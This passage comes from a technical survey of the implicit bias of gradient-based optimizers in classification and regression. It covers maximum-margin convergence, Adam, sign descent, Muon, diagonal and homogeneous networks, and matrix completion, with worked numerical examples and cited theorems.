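Dividing the gradient by its length before each step removes much of the delay, because the steps no longer shrink with the gradient. In the example with inputs (1, 1) and (1, −3), a thousand steps of length 0.1 reduce the angle to the maximum-margin direction to about 0.16 degrees, which is smaller than ordinary gradient descent achieves in a training time of a trillion. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for exponential loss, a version of this method reduces the margin shortfall at the rate log t/√t. *On the Two Faces of Adam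 in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives improved rates from later work, 1/t for normalised gradient descent and log t/t² for accelerated methods.

Such rates for the margin also bound the error in direction. Dohmatob (2020, *Implicit bias of any algorithm*) proves that if a unit vector has margin γ and the maximum is γ*, its distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most 2√((γ* − γ)/γ*). A classifier whose margin is within 1 percent of the maximum is therefore within a distance of 0.2, or about 11 degrees, of that direction. The bound holds for any training algorithm, but it can be loose. In the last row of the table, the margin is about 1 percent below the maximum, but the angle is only about half a degree.

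### Validation loss can rise while the error falls

In logistic regression, the predicted probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−score)), so predicted probabilities move toward 0 and 1 as the weights grow. This reduces the loss on the training data. On new data, some predictions will usually be wrong, and larger weights make those predictions more confident.

In the dataset with ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), take a new input (1, −2) with the true label +1. Its score after t steps is −0.5·log t. After a thousand steps, the predicted probability of the correct label is about 3 percent and the logistic loss is 3.5. After a million steps, the classifier still makes the same mistake, but the probability has fallen to 0.1 percent and the loss has doubled to 6.9.

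Soudry and colleagues prove in general that if ŵ misclassifies at least one example in a validation set (data held back from training), the validation loss grows at least in proportion to log t. The share of misclassified validation examples can fall at the same time, because the direction is still improving. They therefore recommend monitoring the classification error instead of the loss when deciding how long to train. This advice suits someone who needs only labels, but if the probabilities matter, the rising validation loss is a warning that the predictions are becoming overconfident.

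They observed this pattern in an experiment published in 2018 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a constant step size and no explicit penalty on the weights.

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
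|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled between epochs 50 and 4000, while validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. The norm of the last layer grew roughly logarithmically, gaining about 2.2 on average each time the number of epochs doubled. The training loss fits the linear theory less well because it fell faster than 1/t, dropping by a factor of about 3,300 while the number of epochs grew by a factor of 80.

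The experiment is weaker evidence that a growing margin keeps improving predictions after the training error reaches zero. Most of the improvement in validation error came by epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. After that, the error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10's usual test set of 10,000 images, that would be a difference of 20 images, which could be chance. The theorem also doesn't cover a network whose layers all change during training, although later theorems extend a weaker form of the margin result to some nonlinear networks.

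### Heavier tails let distant examples keep their influence

The argument depends on the loss having an exponential tail, which makes all but the closest examples negligible. A loss with a polynomial tail, such as 1/u for large u, has slope −1/u², so an example with twice the score of another has a quarter of its weight, however long training lasts. Examples far from the boundary therefore keep a fixed share of the influence on the direction, and large groups of them can outweigh the support vectors.

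Suppose 1,000 training examples have the input (1, 0), one has the input (0, 1), and all have the label +1. The maximum-margin direction is that of (1, 1), with a margin of 0.71. With the loss exp(−u) and gradient flow from zero, the weights are log(1 + 1000 · time) and log(1 + time). Their ratio approaches 1 slowly, and at a time of one million the first weight is still 1.5 times the second. With the loss 1/u, the cubes of the weights grow as 3000 · time and 3 · time, so the first weight stays about ten times the second. The direction converges to that of (1, 0.1), whose margin is only 0.10.

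In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) construct datasets for the loss u⁻ᵇ in which the maximum margin γ stays constant as the number of examples n grows, while the margin that gradient descent achieves shrinks as n^(−1/(b+1)), or 1/√n for b = 1. They also prove that if the inputs have length at most 1 and the direction of gradient descent converges, then for any convex loss that decreases to zero, it achieves a margin of at least γ²/(2n).

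Very few examples can make the margin of the whole dataset small. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (2020) shows that, with a polynomial tail, gradient descent still gives most training examples a margin comparable to the maximum. In the example above, 1,000 of the 1,001 examples are 0.995 from the boundary, and only the lone example is close to it. This may even be an advantage if the lone example has the wrong label, because the polynomial tail limits the damage, while the exponential tail eventually gives that example as much influence on the direction as the other 1,000 together.

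The boundary between losses that lead to the maximum-margin direction and losses that do not lies close to the polynomial tails. Nacson and colleagues prove convergence to that direction for a broad class of losses whose slopes shrink faster than every power of 1/u, if the directions of the weights and gradients converge. Among the tails they analyse, the exponential tail gives the best rate for fixed step sizes, so changing the loss does not fix the slow convergence. They also point out that the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), behaves differently. It reaches zero at finite weights, so without a penalty gradient descent typically stops at a solution that depends on the starting point.

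Ji and colleagues connect these cases to explicit regularization, as the ridge result did for squared loss. They compare gradient descent with the weights that minimize training loss among all vectors of length at most B. As B grows, the direction of these constrained weights converges if and only if the direction of gradient descent converges, and the two limits are then equal. This common limit is the maximum-margin direction for exponential tails, but it can be a different direction for polynomial tails. They also construct a convex, smooth loss for which there is no limit, because the loss alternates between stretches of exp(−u) and 1/u and the direction oscillates forever.

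### An intercept changes which margin is largest

The theorem concerns classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Most practical models add an intercept b to give the score w·x + b, usually by appending a constant input of 1 and treating b as one more weight. The theorem then applies to the extended inputs, and gradient descent converges to the direction of the (w, b) that minimises ‖w‖² + b² under the constraints, whereas the standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone.

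Suppose there are two training inputs on a line, −1 with label −1 and 5 with label +1. The standard support vector machine puts the boundary halfway between them, at 2, with w = 1/3 and b = −2/3, so w² + b² is about 0.56. Setting w = 0.5 and b = −0.5 also meets the margin constraints and gives 0.50, the smallest possible value. Gradient descent converges to the separator that minimizes w² + b², so its boundary ends up at 1, closer to the negative example.

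If the appended constant is 2 instead of 1, the same intercept needs only half the weight, and gradient descent converges to the standard boundary at 2. As with squared loss, the solution gradient descent reaches depends on the units of the features, including the appended constant.

### When every example is a support vector

The maximum-margin solution is the shortest vector w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. Minimum-norm regression that fits the labels +1 and −1 exactly gives the shortest vector that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = 1. The two vectors are the same if and only if all training examples have the same margin under the maximum-margin solution.

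The maximum-margin solution and the minimum-norm solution for squared loss can differ even with two examples. If the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1) both have the label +1, the maximum-margin solution is (1, 0), which gives scores of 1 and 3. Under squared loss, the score of 3 has an error of 2 because the target is 1. The minimum-norm solution, (1, −2), brings both scores to 1 but reduces the margin from 1 to 0.45.

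*On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives a simple test for when the two solutions agree. As with kernels, the minimum-norm fit is Σ βᵢxᵢ with Kβ = y, where the invertible matrix K now holds the inner products between training inputs. If every βᵢ is zero or has the same sign as its label, this fit also meets the KKT conditions of the hard-margin problem, so it is the maximum-margin solution. In the example, β is (7, −2), and the solutions differ because the second entry has the wrong sign.

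Some algebra shows that βᵢ has the same sign as yᵢ minus the prediction for xᵢ by the minimum-norm fit to all the other examples. The test therefore fails when, for some example, the fit to the others predicts the correct label with a score beyond 1, as the fit to (1, 0) does for (3, 1). This is less likely in high dimensions, where random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and each example carries little information about the rest.

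For independent standard Gaussian features and labels fixed in advance, a rough calculation gives the dimension d at which the test starts to hold. When a model is fit to all the examples but one, its prediction for the remaining example is approximately Gaussian with variance n/d. The largest of n such predictions is about √(2n·log n/d), which falls below 1 when d exceeds 2n·log n. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that Gaussian features have a sharp transition, and Hsu and colleagues report that it occurs at about 2n·log n. For 1,000 examples, that is about 13,800 features. The first guarantee, by Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, requires d > 10n·log n + n − 1. For 1,000 examples, that is about 70,000 features, and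 the guarantee then holds with probability at least 0.998.

Real features seldom have equal variances, and dominant ones reduce the effective number of dimensions. In a 2020 simulation, Muthukumar and colleagues used 529 examples and 12,167 Gaussian features, 23 of which had a larger variance than the rest. Every example was a support vector even when the larger variance was about 6.6 times the smaller one, a case their theorem did not cover. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) proves that the solutions also coincide when the inputs form two clusters, one for each label. If the features have equal variances within each cluster, the proof requires a dimension of at least a constant times n², along with conditions on the distance between the clusters.

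Under these conditions, training a linear classifier from zero with squared loss and training it with logistic loss converge to the same direction. Squared loss converges much faster, because its error shrinks by a constant factor at every step, rather than as 1/log t as with logistic loss.

The coincidence also bears on Vardi's argument that wide margins explain why linear classifiers predict well. Classical bounds guarantee a low error if only a small fraction of the examples are support vectors, so they don't help when all of them are. Hsu and colleagues add that, in the settings they consider, bounds based on the margin never fall below a constant such as 1/√2. Yet Muthukumar and colleagues prove that in some of these settings the maximum-margin classifier's error on new data approaches zero as the number of examples grows. This low error must be due to the distribution of the inputs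 and the true weights, which the margin bounds ignore.

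## Other optimizers choose other solutions

Gradient descent maximises the Euclidean margin because it uses Euclidean length to measure its steps. An optimizer that uses a different measure can end at a different classifier, even with the same data, model and loss.

### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

If g is the gradient at the current weights, a small step v changes the loss by about g·v. Steepest descent finds the v that minimises

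g·v + ½‖v‖²

and adds η times that v to the weights. The norm in the second term determines which steps count as large:

- With the Euclidean norm, v = −g, which is gradient descent.
- With the max norm, the largest absolute value of any coordinate, moving the other coordinates as far as the largest one costs nothing extra. All the weights therefore move by the same amount, each against the sign of its gradient. This is sign descent.
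- With the sum of absolute values, the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient. This is coordinate descent.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent under any norm, on separable data with exponential loss, reaches the maximum margin measured in that norm. The result holds from every starting point if the steps are small enough. If only one direction attains this margin, the direction of the weights converges to it.

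With a single training input (1, 2) labeled +1, the gradient always points along −(1, 2). Starting from zero, gradient descent therefore moves along (1, 2), sign descent along (1, 1), and coordinate descent along (0, 1).

| Optimizer | Direction | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | Sum-norm margin | Score at (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 | −1 |
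| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Each direction has the largest margin in its own norm. All three classifiers fit the training example, but only the one from sign descent labels the new point (3, −2) as positive.

AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, can be described as coordinate descent on exponential loss, with one coordinate for each classifier. Gunasekar and colleagues note that AdaBoost's good predictions at first seemed mysterious, and that researchers later explained them by an implicit bias toward a small sum of absolute weights. The condition on step size matters because if each step goes all the way to the lowest loss along its coordinate, the steps can become infinite and the weights can converge in a different direction.

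Squared loss has no equally general rule. Steepest descent can miss the interpolating solution nearest to the start in its own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues showed this with two examples, (1, 1, 1) with output 1 and (1, 2, 0) with output 10, and the norm (Σ|wᵢ|^(4/3))^(3/4). The endpoint changed with the step size, and even infinitesimal steps missed the nearest solution. The early steps affect the endpoint here, whereas on separable data the weights eventually grow so large that the early steps have a negligible effect.

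A different family, mirror descent, does have a rule for squared loss. It applies the gradient step to ∇ψ(w) instead of w, where ψ is a strongly convex function. The change in ∇ψ(w) is then always a combination of training inputs, and the earlier proof for gradient descent carries over. If training reaches zero loss, the endpoint is the interpolating solution that minimises

ψ(w) − ψ(w0) − ∇ψ(w0)·(w − w0).

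With ψ(w) = ½‖w‖², this is half the squared distance from the start.

### Adam and its small constant

Adam, one of the most widely used optimizers in deep learning, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of its gradient, and v, of its squared gradient. A step changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where the stability constant ε prevents division by zero and is 10⁻⁸ by default in the PyTorch software library. If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to the gradient and √v to its absolute value. Their ratio is then close to +1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent.

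Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that Adam's max-norm margin converges to the maximum when ε is zero. They assume that every step uses all the training examples, that no coordinate of the gradient is zero at the start, and that Adam's running average of the gradient discounts old values at least as fast as its running average of the squared gradient. The step sizes must shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, as they do when proportional to t^(−a) with 0 < a ≤ 1. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the margin falls short of the maximum by at most a constant times t^(−1/4), which shrinks much faster than the 1/log t of gradient descent. As with normalised gradient descent, the convergence is faster because the steps do not shrink with the gradient.

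Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that seems to contradict this one. In 2022, Wang and others proved that Adam with a positive ε converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. Their proof relies on the gradient eventually becoming much smaller than ε. The denominator in Adam's update is then almost exactly ε for every weight, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a very large step size.

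The single training input (1, 2) shows how long this takes. Suppose Adam behaves like sign descent until the loss exp(−score) reaches 10⁻⁸, and like gradient descent afterwards. With Adam's step size set to 0.001, the first phase takes about 6,000 steps and ends at weights of about (6.1, 6.1). The second phase adds a growing multiple of (1, 2), and the predicted label of (3, −2) becomes negative once that multiple passes 6.1. This happens after roughly 4 · 10¹⁵ steps, when the loss is about 5 · 10⁻²².

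*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* proves this separation of time scales for full-batch Adam with a small fixed ε and steps proportional to t^(−a). For a between 1/3 and 1, the steps become gradient-like after a number of iterations proportional to log(1/ε)^(1/(1−a)), while the classifier is still close to the maximum max-norm margin. Unless one direction maximizes both margins, getting close to the maximum Euclidean margin takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of 1/ε, or exponentially in such a power when a = 1. In experiments with 64 examples, 128 features and ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83 percent of the gap in Euclidean margin remained when Adam's steps differed from a rescaled gradient by 6 percent.

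Both theorems are therefore correct, but the one with ε = 0 describes realistic training better. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a million iterations of Adam with ε = 10⁻⁸ led to the max-norm margin, as did Adam without ε. However, they chose the dataset, out of ten random ones, on which the two maximum-margin directions differed most.

AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients instead of a running average. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that these sums stay bounded on separable data. Early gradients therefore continue to influence the updates, and the direction the weights converge to can depend on the starting point and step size.

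### Small batches can change Adam's limit

Plain stochastic gradient descent maximizes the Euclidean margin at every batch size, but the solution Adam approaches can change with batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows this for training on one example at a time with ε = 0.

Adam's v tracks the square of the average gradient with full batches, but the average of the squared gradients with single examples, which is larger when the examples disagree. Suppose two examples both push one weight up by 0.5, while they push a second weight by 1 and −0.9. The totals are 1 and 0.1, but full-batch Adam moves both weights equally far. If v sums the separate squares, the steps are proportional to 1/√0.5 = 1.41 and 0.1/√1.81 = 0.07, so the first weight moves 19 times as far.

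The effect on the final classifier depends on the data. Baek and colleagues construct datasets in which all coordinates of an input have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2). Each example then contributes equally to v for every weight, so Adam no longer scales the weights separately. They prove that one-example Adam reaches the Euclidean maximum margin on such data if the loss goes to zero and the steps shrink as t^(−a) with 2/3 < a ≤ 1. Full-batch Adam reaches the max-norm margin on the same data. On ten random Gaussian inputs with 50 features, one-example Adam converged to a direction different from both. On a third dataset, it reached the max-norm direction.

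Consider a close approximation to one-example Adam in which v, the running average of squared gradients, has a very long memory. If its direction converges, the limit is the maximum-margin solution for the norm √(wᵀMw), where M is a diagonal matrix. The entries of M depend on the training inputs and on how much each support vector contributes to the solution, so the norm and the solution determine each other.

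Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, study how batch size affects a family of optimizers whose steps have a fixed length in the chosen norm. They find that without momentum, small batches can prevent such an optimizer from fitting the data at all. A two-class version of their counterexample has the input (1, −0.1) with label +1 and (0.1, −1) with label −1. The weights (1, 1) separate these examples. But a sign descent step on the first example alone always adds a positive multiple of (1, −1), and a step on the second alone subtracts one. Weights that start at zero therefore remain multiples of (1, −1), which give both inputs the same label. Full-batch sign descent adds the two gradients before taking signs and moves along (1, 1) from its first step.

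Momentum helps because it averages the gradients of several batches before the optimizer takes signs. Let m be the number of batches per pass through the data, β the share of the old average that each step keeps, and R a bound on the sum of absolute values in any input. With steps proportional to t^(−a), Li and colleagues guarantee a limiting margin of at least

γ − 2(1 − β) · m(m² − 1) · R,

if this is positive, where γ is the maximum margin in the optimizer's norm. The loss vanishes as β approaches 1 or as the batch grows to the full dataset.

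The bound is very conservative. With m = 10 and β = 0.99, the subtracted term is 19.8R, but γ cannot exceed 2R, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In the paper's experiment with 200 examples, the classifier still converged to the maximum-margin solution under these settings, but with β = 0.5 it did not reach it. A correction that uses the full gradient once per pass restores the full-batch limit for every batch size, though the proven convergence rate is slower.

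### Large steps make the loss oscillate

With squared loss, a step size above the limit makes gradient descent diverge. Large steps are less of a problem with logistic loss because its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, which bounds the overshoot, and because its curvature shrinks as the scores grow.

The inputs (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −2), both labeled +1, have the maximum-margin direction (1, 0). The classical theorem that gradient descent on the total logistic loss converges to this direction requires a step size below about 1.6. With a step size of 10 and weights starting at zero, the loss goes from 1.4 to 4.9, 9.7, 14.7, 4.6, 9.3 and 14.5. The second weight jumps between roughly −15, −5 and 5 because each step improves the fit to one example and worsens the fit to the other.

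Meanwhile, the two examples together increase the first weight by about 1 per step. After just over 40 steps, it is large enough to keep both scores positive. The curvature is then so low that a step size of 10 no longer overshoots, and the loss falls steadily. After 50 steps, the weights are about (42, −0.2), within half a degree of the maximum-margin direction.

Wu and others extended the margin theorem to arbitrarily large constant step sizes in a 2023 analysis, which Zhang and colleagues cite. A large step size affects the path but not the limiting direction.

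### Adam and Muon on networks

Muon is a recent optimizer for weight matrices. It decomposes the running average of the gradient into UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along perpendicular directions. It then steps along −UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1, much as sign descent sets the magnitude of every nonzero gradient entry to 1. This is steepest descent with momentum in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Fan and others that full-batch steepest descent in this norm maximizes the margin measured in the same norm for multiclass linear models.

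*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends such results to homogeneous networks, whose output is multiplied by c^L when all parameters are multiplied by c. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) had already covered steepest descent without momentum on these networks. Gronich and Vardi show that as the steps shrink, an optimizer with momentum follows the path of one without it more and more closely. Its limiting direction is then the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem in the optimizer's own norm. That norm is the max norm for Adam without ε and the largest spectral norm among the layers for Muon.

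The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Training uses the full gradient and infinitesimal steps, and the step-size schedule must shrink faster than t^(1/L − 1) while its integral stays infinite. For L = 3, this means faster than t^(−2/3), so 1/t is allowed. The network must be smooth in its parameters, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. Gronich and Vardi also assume that the direction converges to one with a positive margin. Even under these assumptions, a KKT point need not have the largest margin, so the theorem identifies the relevant norm but not which solution the network reaches.

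### Implicit bias as a prior

One can try to interpret an optimizer's implicit bias as a prior. The maximum-margin solution is the smallest w that meets the margin constraints, so it is also the most probable such w under a prior density proportional to exp(−‖w‖). Under this interpretation, switching from gradient descent to sign descent changes the prior without any new information about the problem. In the example with the input (1, 2), that switch alone reverses the prediction at (3, −2).

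None of these priors is best in general. Coordinate descent suits problems in which few features matter, and sign descent suits those in which many matter about equally. *On the Two Faces of Adam* makes the same point about Adam, whose slow drift from one margin to the other can improve or worsen predictions depending on the data distribution. Changing a feature's units can also change the predictions. If someone records the second feature in units ten times smaller, sign descent converges to (1, 10) in the original units and now labels (3, −2) as negative.

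When Adam trains on single examples, the norm can't be interpreted as a Bayesian prior, because a prior is chosen before seeing the data and this norm depends partly on the training examples. Predicting which classifier training will produce requires knowing the optimizer, batch size and stopping time as well as the data and model class.

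## Deep networks: where a margin or norm still describes the choice, and where it does not

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters, and many parameter settings can represent the same function. A network that can represent only linear functions may therefore reach a different solution from an ordinary linear model. A margin or norm still identifies the solution for many of these networks. For nonlinear networks trained with logistic loss, the general theorems guarantee only first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, and for some networks trained with squared loss, no norm describes the outcome.

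### Fully connected linear networks keep the Euclidean margin

A linear network multiplies its input by k weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear between them. The last matrix has a single row, so the product of all the matrices is one vector w, and the network computes w·x like any linear model. Training differs because the effect on w of changing one matrix depends on the current values of the others.

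In fully connected networks, where every entry of every matrix is free to change, this difference disappears in the limit. Vardi reports that if gradient flow brings the logistic loss to zero, the direction of w converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) show in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that each matrix approaches a matrix of rank one, whose output depends on only one direction of its input and is always a multiple of a single vector. That vector lies along the one input direction that affects the next matrix's output. All k matrices also end with equal norms.

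The alignment explains why the margin stays Euclidean. If w has length r, the smallest k matrices that produce it are aligned and each have norm r^(1/k), so their squared norms add up to k·r^(2/k). This total depends only on r and increases with it, so the shortest parameters that meet the margin constraints also give the shortest w.

### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own chain of k weights, and the product of the chain is the weight wᵢ. The chains share nothing, so the smallest possible sum of squared parameters is

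k · Σ |wᵢ|^(2/k).

For k = 2, this measure is twice the sum of absolute values. On the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, it equals 6 at (1, 2) and 5 at the sparse solution (0, 2.5). Larger k favours sparse solutions more strongly. Vardi cites a 2018 proof that, on separable data with logistic loss, gradient flow favours classifiers with a large margin relative to this measure. The same work found a preference for predictors with few frequencies in linear convolutional networks.

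Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, give an exact answer for squared loss. Their depth-2 network uses the weights wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ², and every aᵢ and bᵢ starts at the same value α. The network therefore starts with a prediction of zero and can still reach negative weights. If gradient flow converges to an interpolating solution, it is the one that minimises

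Σ α² · q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, the ratios wᵢ/α² are small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so the network converges to the minimum-norm solution. When α is tiny, the ratios are huge and q(z) grows like |z|·log|z|, so the rescaled sum approaches the sum of the absolute values |wᵢ|.

For the training input (1, 2) with output 5, this rule gives the following solutions:

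| Starting value α | Solution (w1, w2) | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 2.58 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.51 |

This happens because each aᵢ grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The second input is twice the first, so log a₂ rises twice as fast as log a₁. Starting from α = 0.01, a₂ has to grow by a factor of about 158 to reach √2.49, while a₁ grows only by the square root of that factor, to about 0.126, and its square is 0.016. Starting from α = 10, all the parameters change by less than 1 percent, so their growth is almost linear, as in an ordinary linear model.

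Large starting weights thus lead to the kernel regime, and so can great width. Researchers call the opposite limit, where α is tiny, the rich regime. The relative sizes of the starting weights affect the solution except in this limit. If the parameters for the first input start twice as large as those for the second, the solution for large α is (2.5, 1.25), but for tiny α it is still (0, 2.5).

Reaching the rich limit can require absurdly small starting weights. Woodworth and colleagues prove that α must sometimes be exponentially small at depth 2, but only polynomially small at depth 3 or more. Suppose the training input is (1, 1.1) instead, again with output 5. The two coordinates now grow at nearly the same rate, and the sparse solution (0, 4.55) is harder to reach:

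| First weight as a share of the second | α needed at depth 2 | α needed at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 · 10⁻⁶ | 0.12 |
| 1% | 2 · 10⁻¹¹ | 0.04 |

These numbers also show that gradient flow does not always find the solution whose parameters are nearest to the start. At depth 2, the nearest solution already has a first weight of 10 percent when α is about 0.08. Distance in parameter space gives the correct limits for very large and very small α, but a badly wrong value of α for the transition between them.

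Whether sparsity helps depends on the problem. Woodworth and colleagues consider regression with d random features, of which only r affect the output. To predict well, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values needs a number of examples proportional to r·log d, while the minimum-norm solution needs a number proportional to d. With 1,000 features and 5 relevant ones, that is about 35 examples against 1,000, ignoring constants. But tiny starting weights slow training, because the gradient vanishes when all the parameters are zero. In the group's 2020 experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard starting weights were close to the edge of the kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that such intermediate values may be a good compromise.

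With logistic loss, the starting weights should eventually stop mattering, but this can take too long to happen in practice. Take the depth-2 diagonal network with the single input (1, 2), label +1, the loss exp(−score) and α = 10. The theorem predicts a final direction of (0, 1). At a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, the direction is still almost exactly (1, 2), and the second weight reaches 20 times the first only when the loss is about 10^(−35,000). Vardi reaches the same conclusion from a general analysis of these networks in which training stops at a fixed loss.

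### Homogeneous networks reach a KKT point

Nonlinear networks have no single natural norm for the functions they compute, so the general theorems measure the length of the parameters θ instead. They concern homogeneous networks, whose output scales with the L-th power of the parameters. ReLU networks qualify if they have no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and no bias terms after the first hidden layer. The margin problem is

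minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Once the average exponential loss falls below 1/n, the network classifies all n training examples correctly, because a single mistake would contribute at least 1/n. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that from then on the margin, the smallest label times score divided by ‖θ‖^L, increases almost steadily. They also prove that every limit point of the parameters' direction is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. Ji and Telgarsky prove that under gradient flow the direction converges to a single limit for networks built from the usual operations, such as ReLU units, convolutions and max-pooling.

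The theorems do not guarantee that training reaches the loss threshold. They also do not guarantee that it maximises the margin, because the problem is no longer convex. Vardi, citing *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021), notes that the KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum, but that a point satisfying them may not be even a local optimum.

Training can get stuck, as in a four-parameter network with output u1·v1·x1 + u2·v2·x2 and a single training example, (1, 2) with label +1. Training starts at u1 = v1 = 1 and u2 = v2 = 0. The gradient with respect to u2 is proportional to v2, and the gradient with respect to v2 is proportional to u2, so both stay at zero. Meanwhile, u1 and v1 grow without limit, and the direction of (u1, v1, u2, v2) stays that of (1, 1, 0, 0).

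That point meets the KKT conditions because it satisfies the constraint exactly and the gradient of the constraint there is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the parameter vector itself. Its squared length is 2. Setting u2 = v2 = 1/√2 and the other two parameters to zero also satisfies the constraint, but with a squared length of 1. The point (1, 1, 0, 0) is not even a local optimum. Raising u2 and v2 to a small value ε adds 2ε² to the output, which allows u1·v1 to fall by the same amount. The squared length then drops to 2 − 2ε².

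A starting value of exactly zero is artificial, so suppose u2 and v2 start at 0.1. Gradient flow now approaches the maximum-margin direction, but u2 does not equal u1 until both reach 10. The score is then 300 and the loss is exp(−300), about 10⁻¹³⁰. Rounding error would make the computed gradient useless long before then.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro also show that, in a network with one hidden layer, a KKT point is a local optimum if no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. The stuck network violates this condition because its second hidden unit receives u2·x2 = 0.

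Stronger results exist for special data. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites one for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of removing them. If the data are linearly separable and each example also appears with its input and label negated, gradient flow eventually reaches a linear classifier, even though the network could also fit the data with many curved boundaries.

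Even if training reached a true maximum of the margin in parameter space, we could not conclude from that alone that the network predicts well. Researchers have proved error bounds for networks with large margins, but Vardi says nobody knows how tight these bounds are or whether they give useful guarantees at realistic sample sizes.

### Infinitely many hidden units allow a global maximum

The four-parameter network got stuck because it lacked a useful unit, and gradient descent could not create one. A very wide network can start with units pointing in every direction. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) use this to prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many units.

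One can describe the network by how its units are distributed over all parameter directions, weighting each unit by its squared length. If this distribution covers every direction at the start of training and later converges, its limit globally maximizes the margin, measured relative to the function's variation norm. For ReLU units, this norm is, up to a constant factor, the smallest total that can produce the function when each unit contributes the length of its input weights times the size of its output weight. It is like the sum of absolute weights in a linear model that has a separate feature for every possible hidden unit.

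The proof assumes that the distribution and the relative influence of the training examples both converge. Chizat and Bach leave open whether this always happens. The proof also requires a unit that is smooth in its parameters, so it covers squared ReLU but not ordinary ReLU, and it gives no bound on the number of units or the training time. Their experiments with ordinary ReLU networks still agreed with the theory.

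Training only the output layer leads instead to a maximum-margin classifier for a kernel. The two solutions can differ greatly when the labels depend on only a few directions of a high-dimensional input. Chizat and Bach prove that the margin in the variation norm then doesn't shrink as the number of irrelevant dimensions grows, and derive an error bound that doesn't depend on that number. The kernel classifier has no such guarantee. The implicit bias toward a large variation-norm margin is therefore a reason to expect good predictions, but only for data with this structure.

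### Matrix completion: the norm grows while the rank falls

It once seemed that a suitable norm might describe the outcome of training for every network. Researchers tested this idea on matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a partly observed matrix. The model is a two-layer linear network, written as a product UVᵀ of two matrices, and training minimises the squared error on the observed entries.

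For small starting values, the natural guess was that gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This norm extends the sum of absolute values from vectors to matrices and favours low rank. Woodworth and colleagues prove a version of this guess for measurement matrices that commute, in the limit of infinite width. When U and V have k columns and random starting entries of typical size α, the outcome depends on α²k. Small values of α²k lead to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, and large values to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm of the entries.

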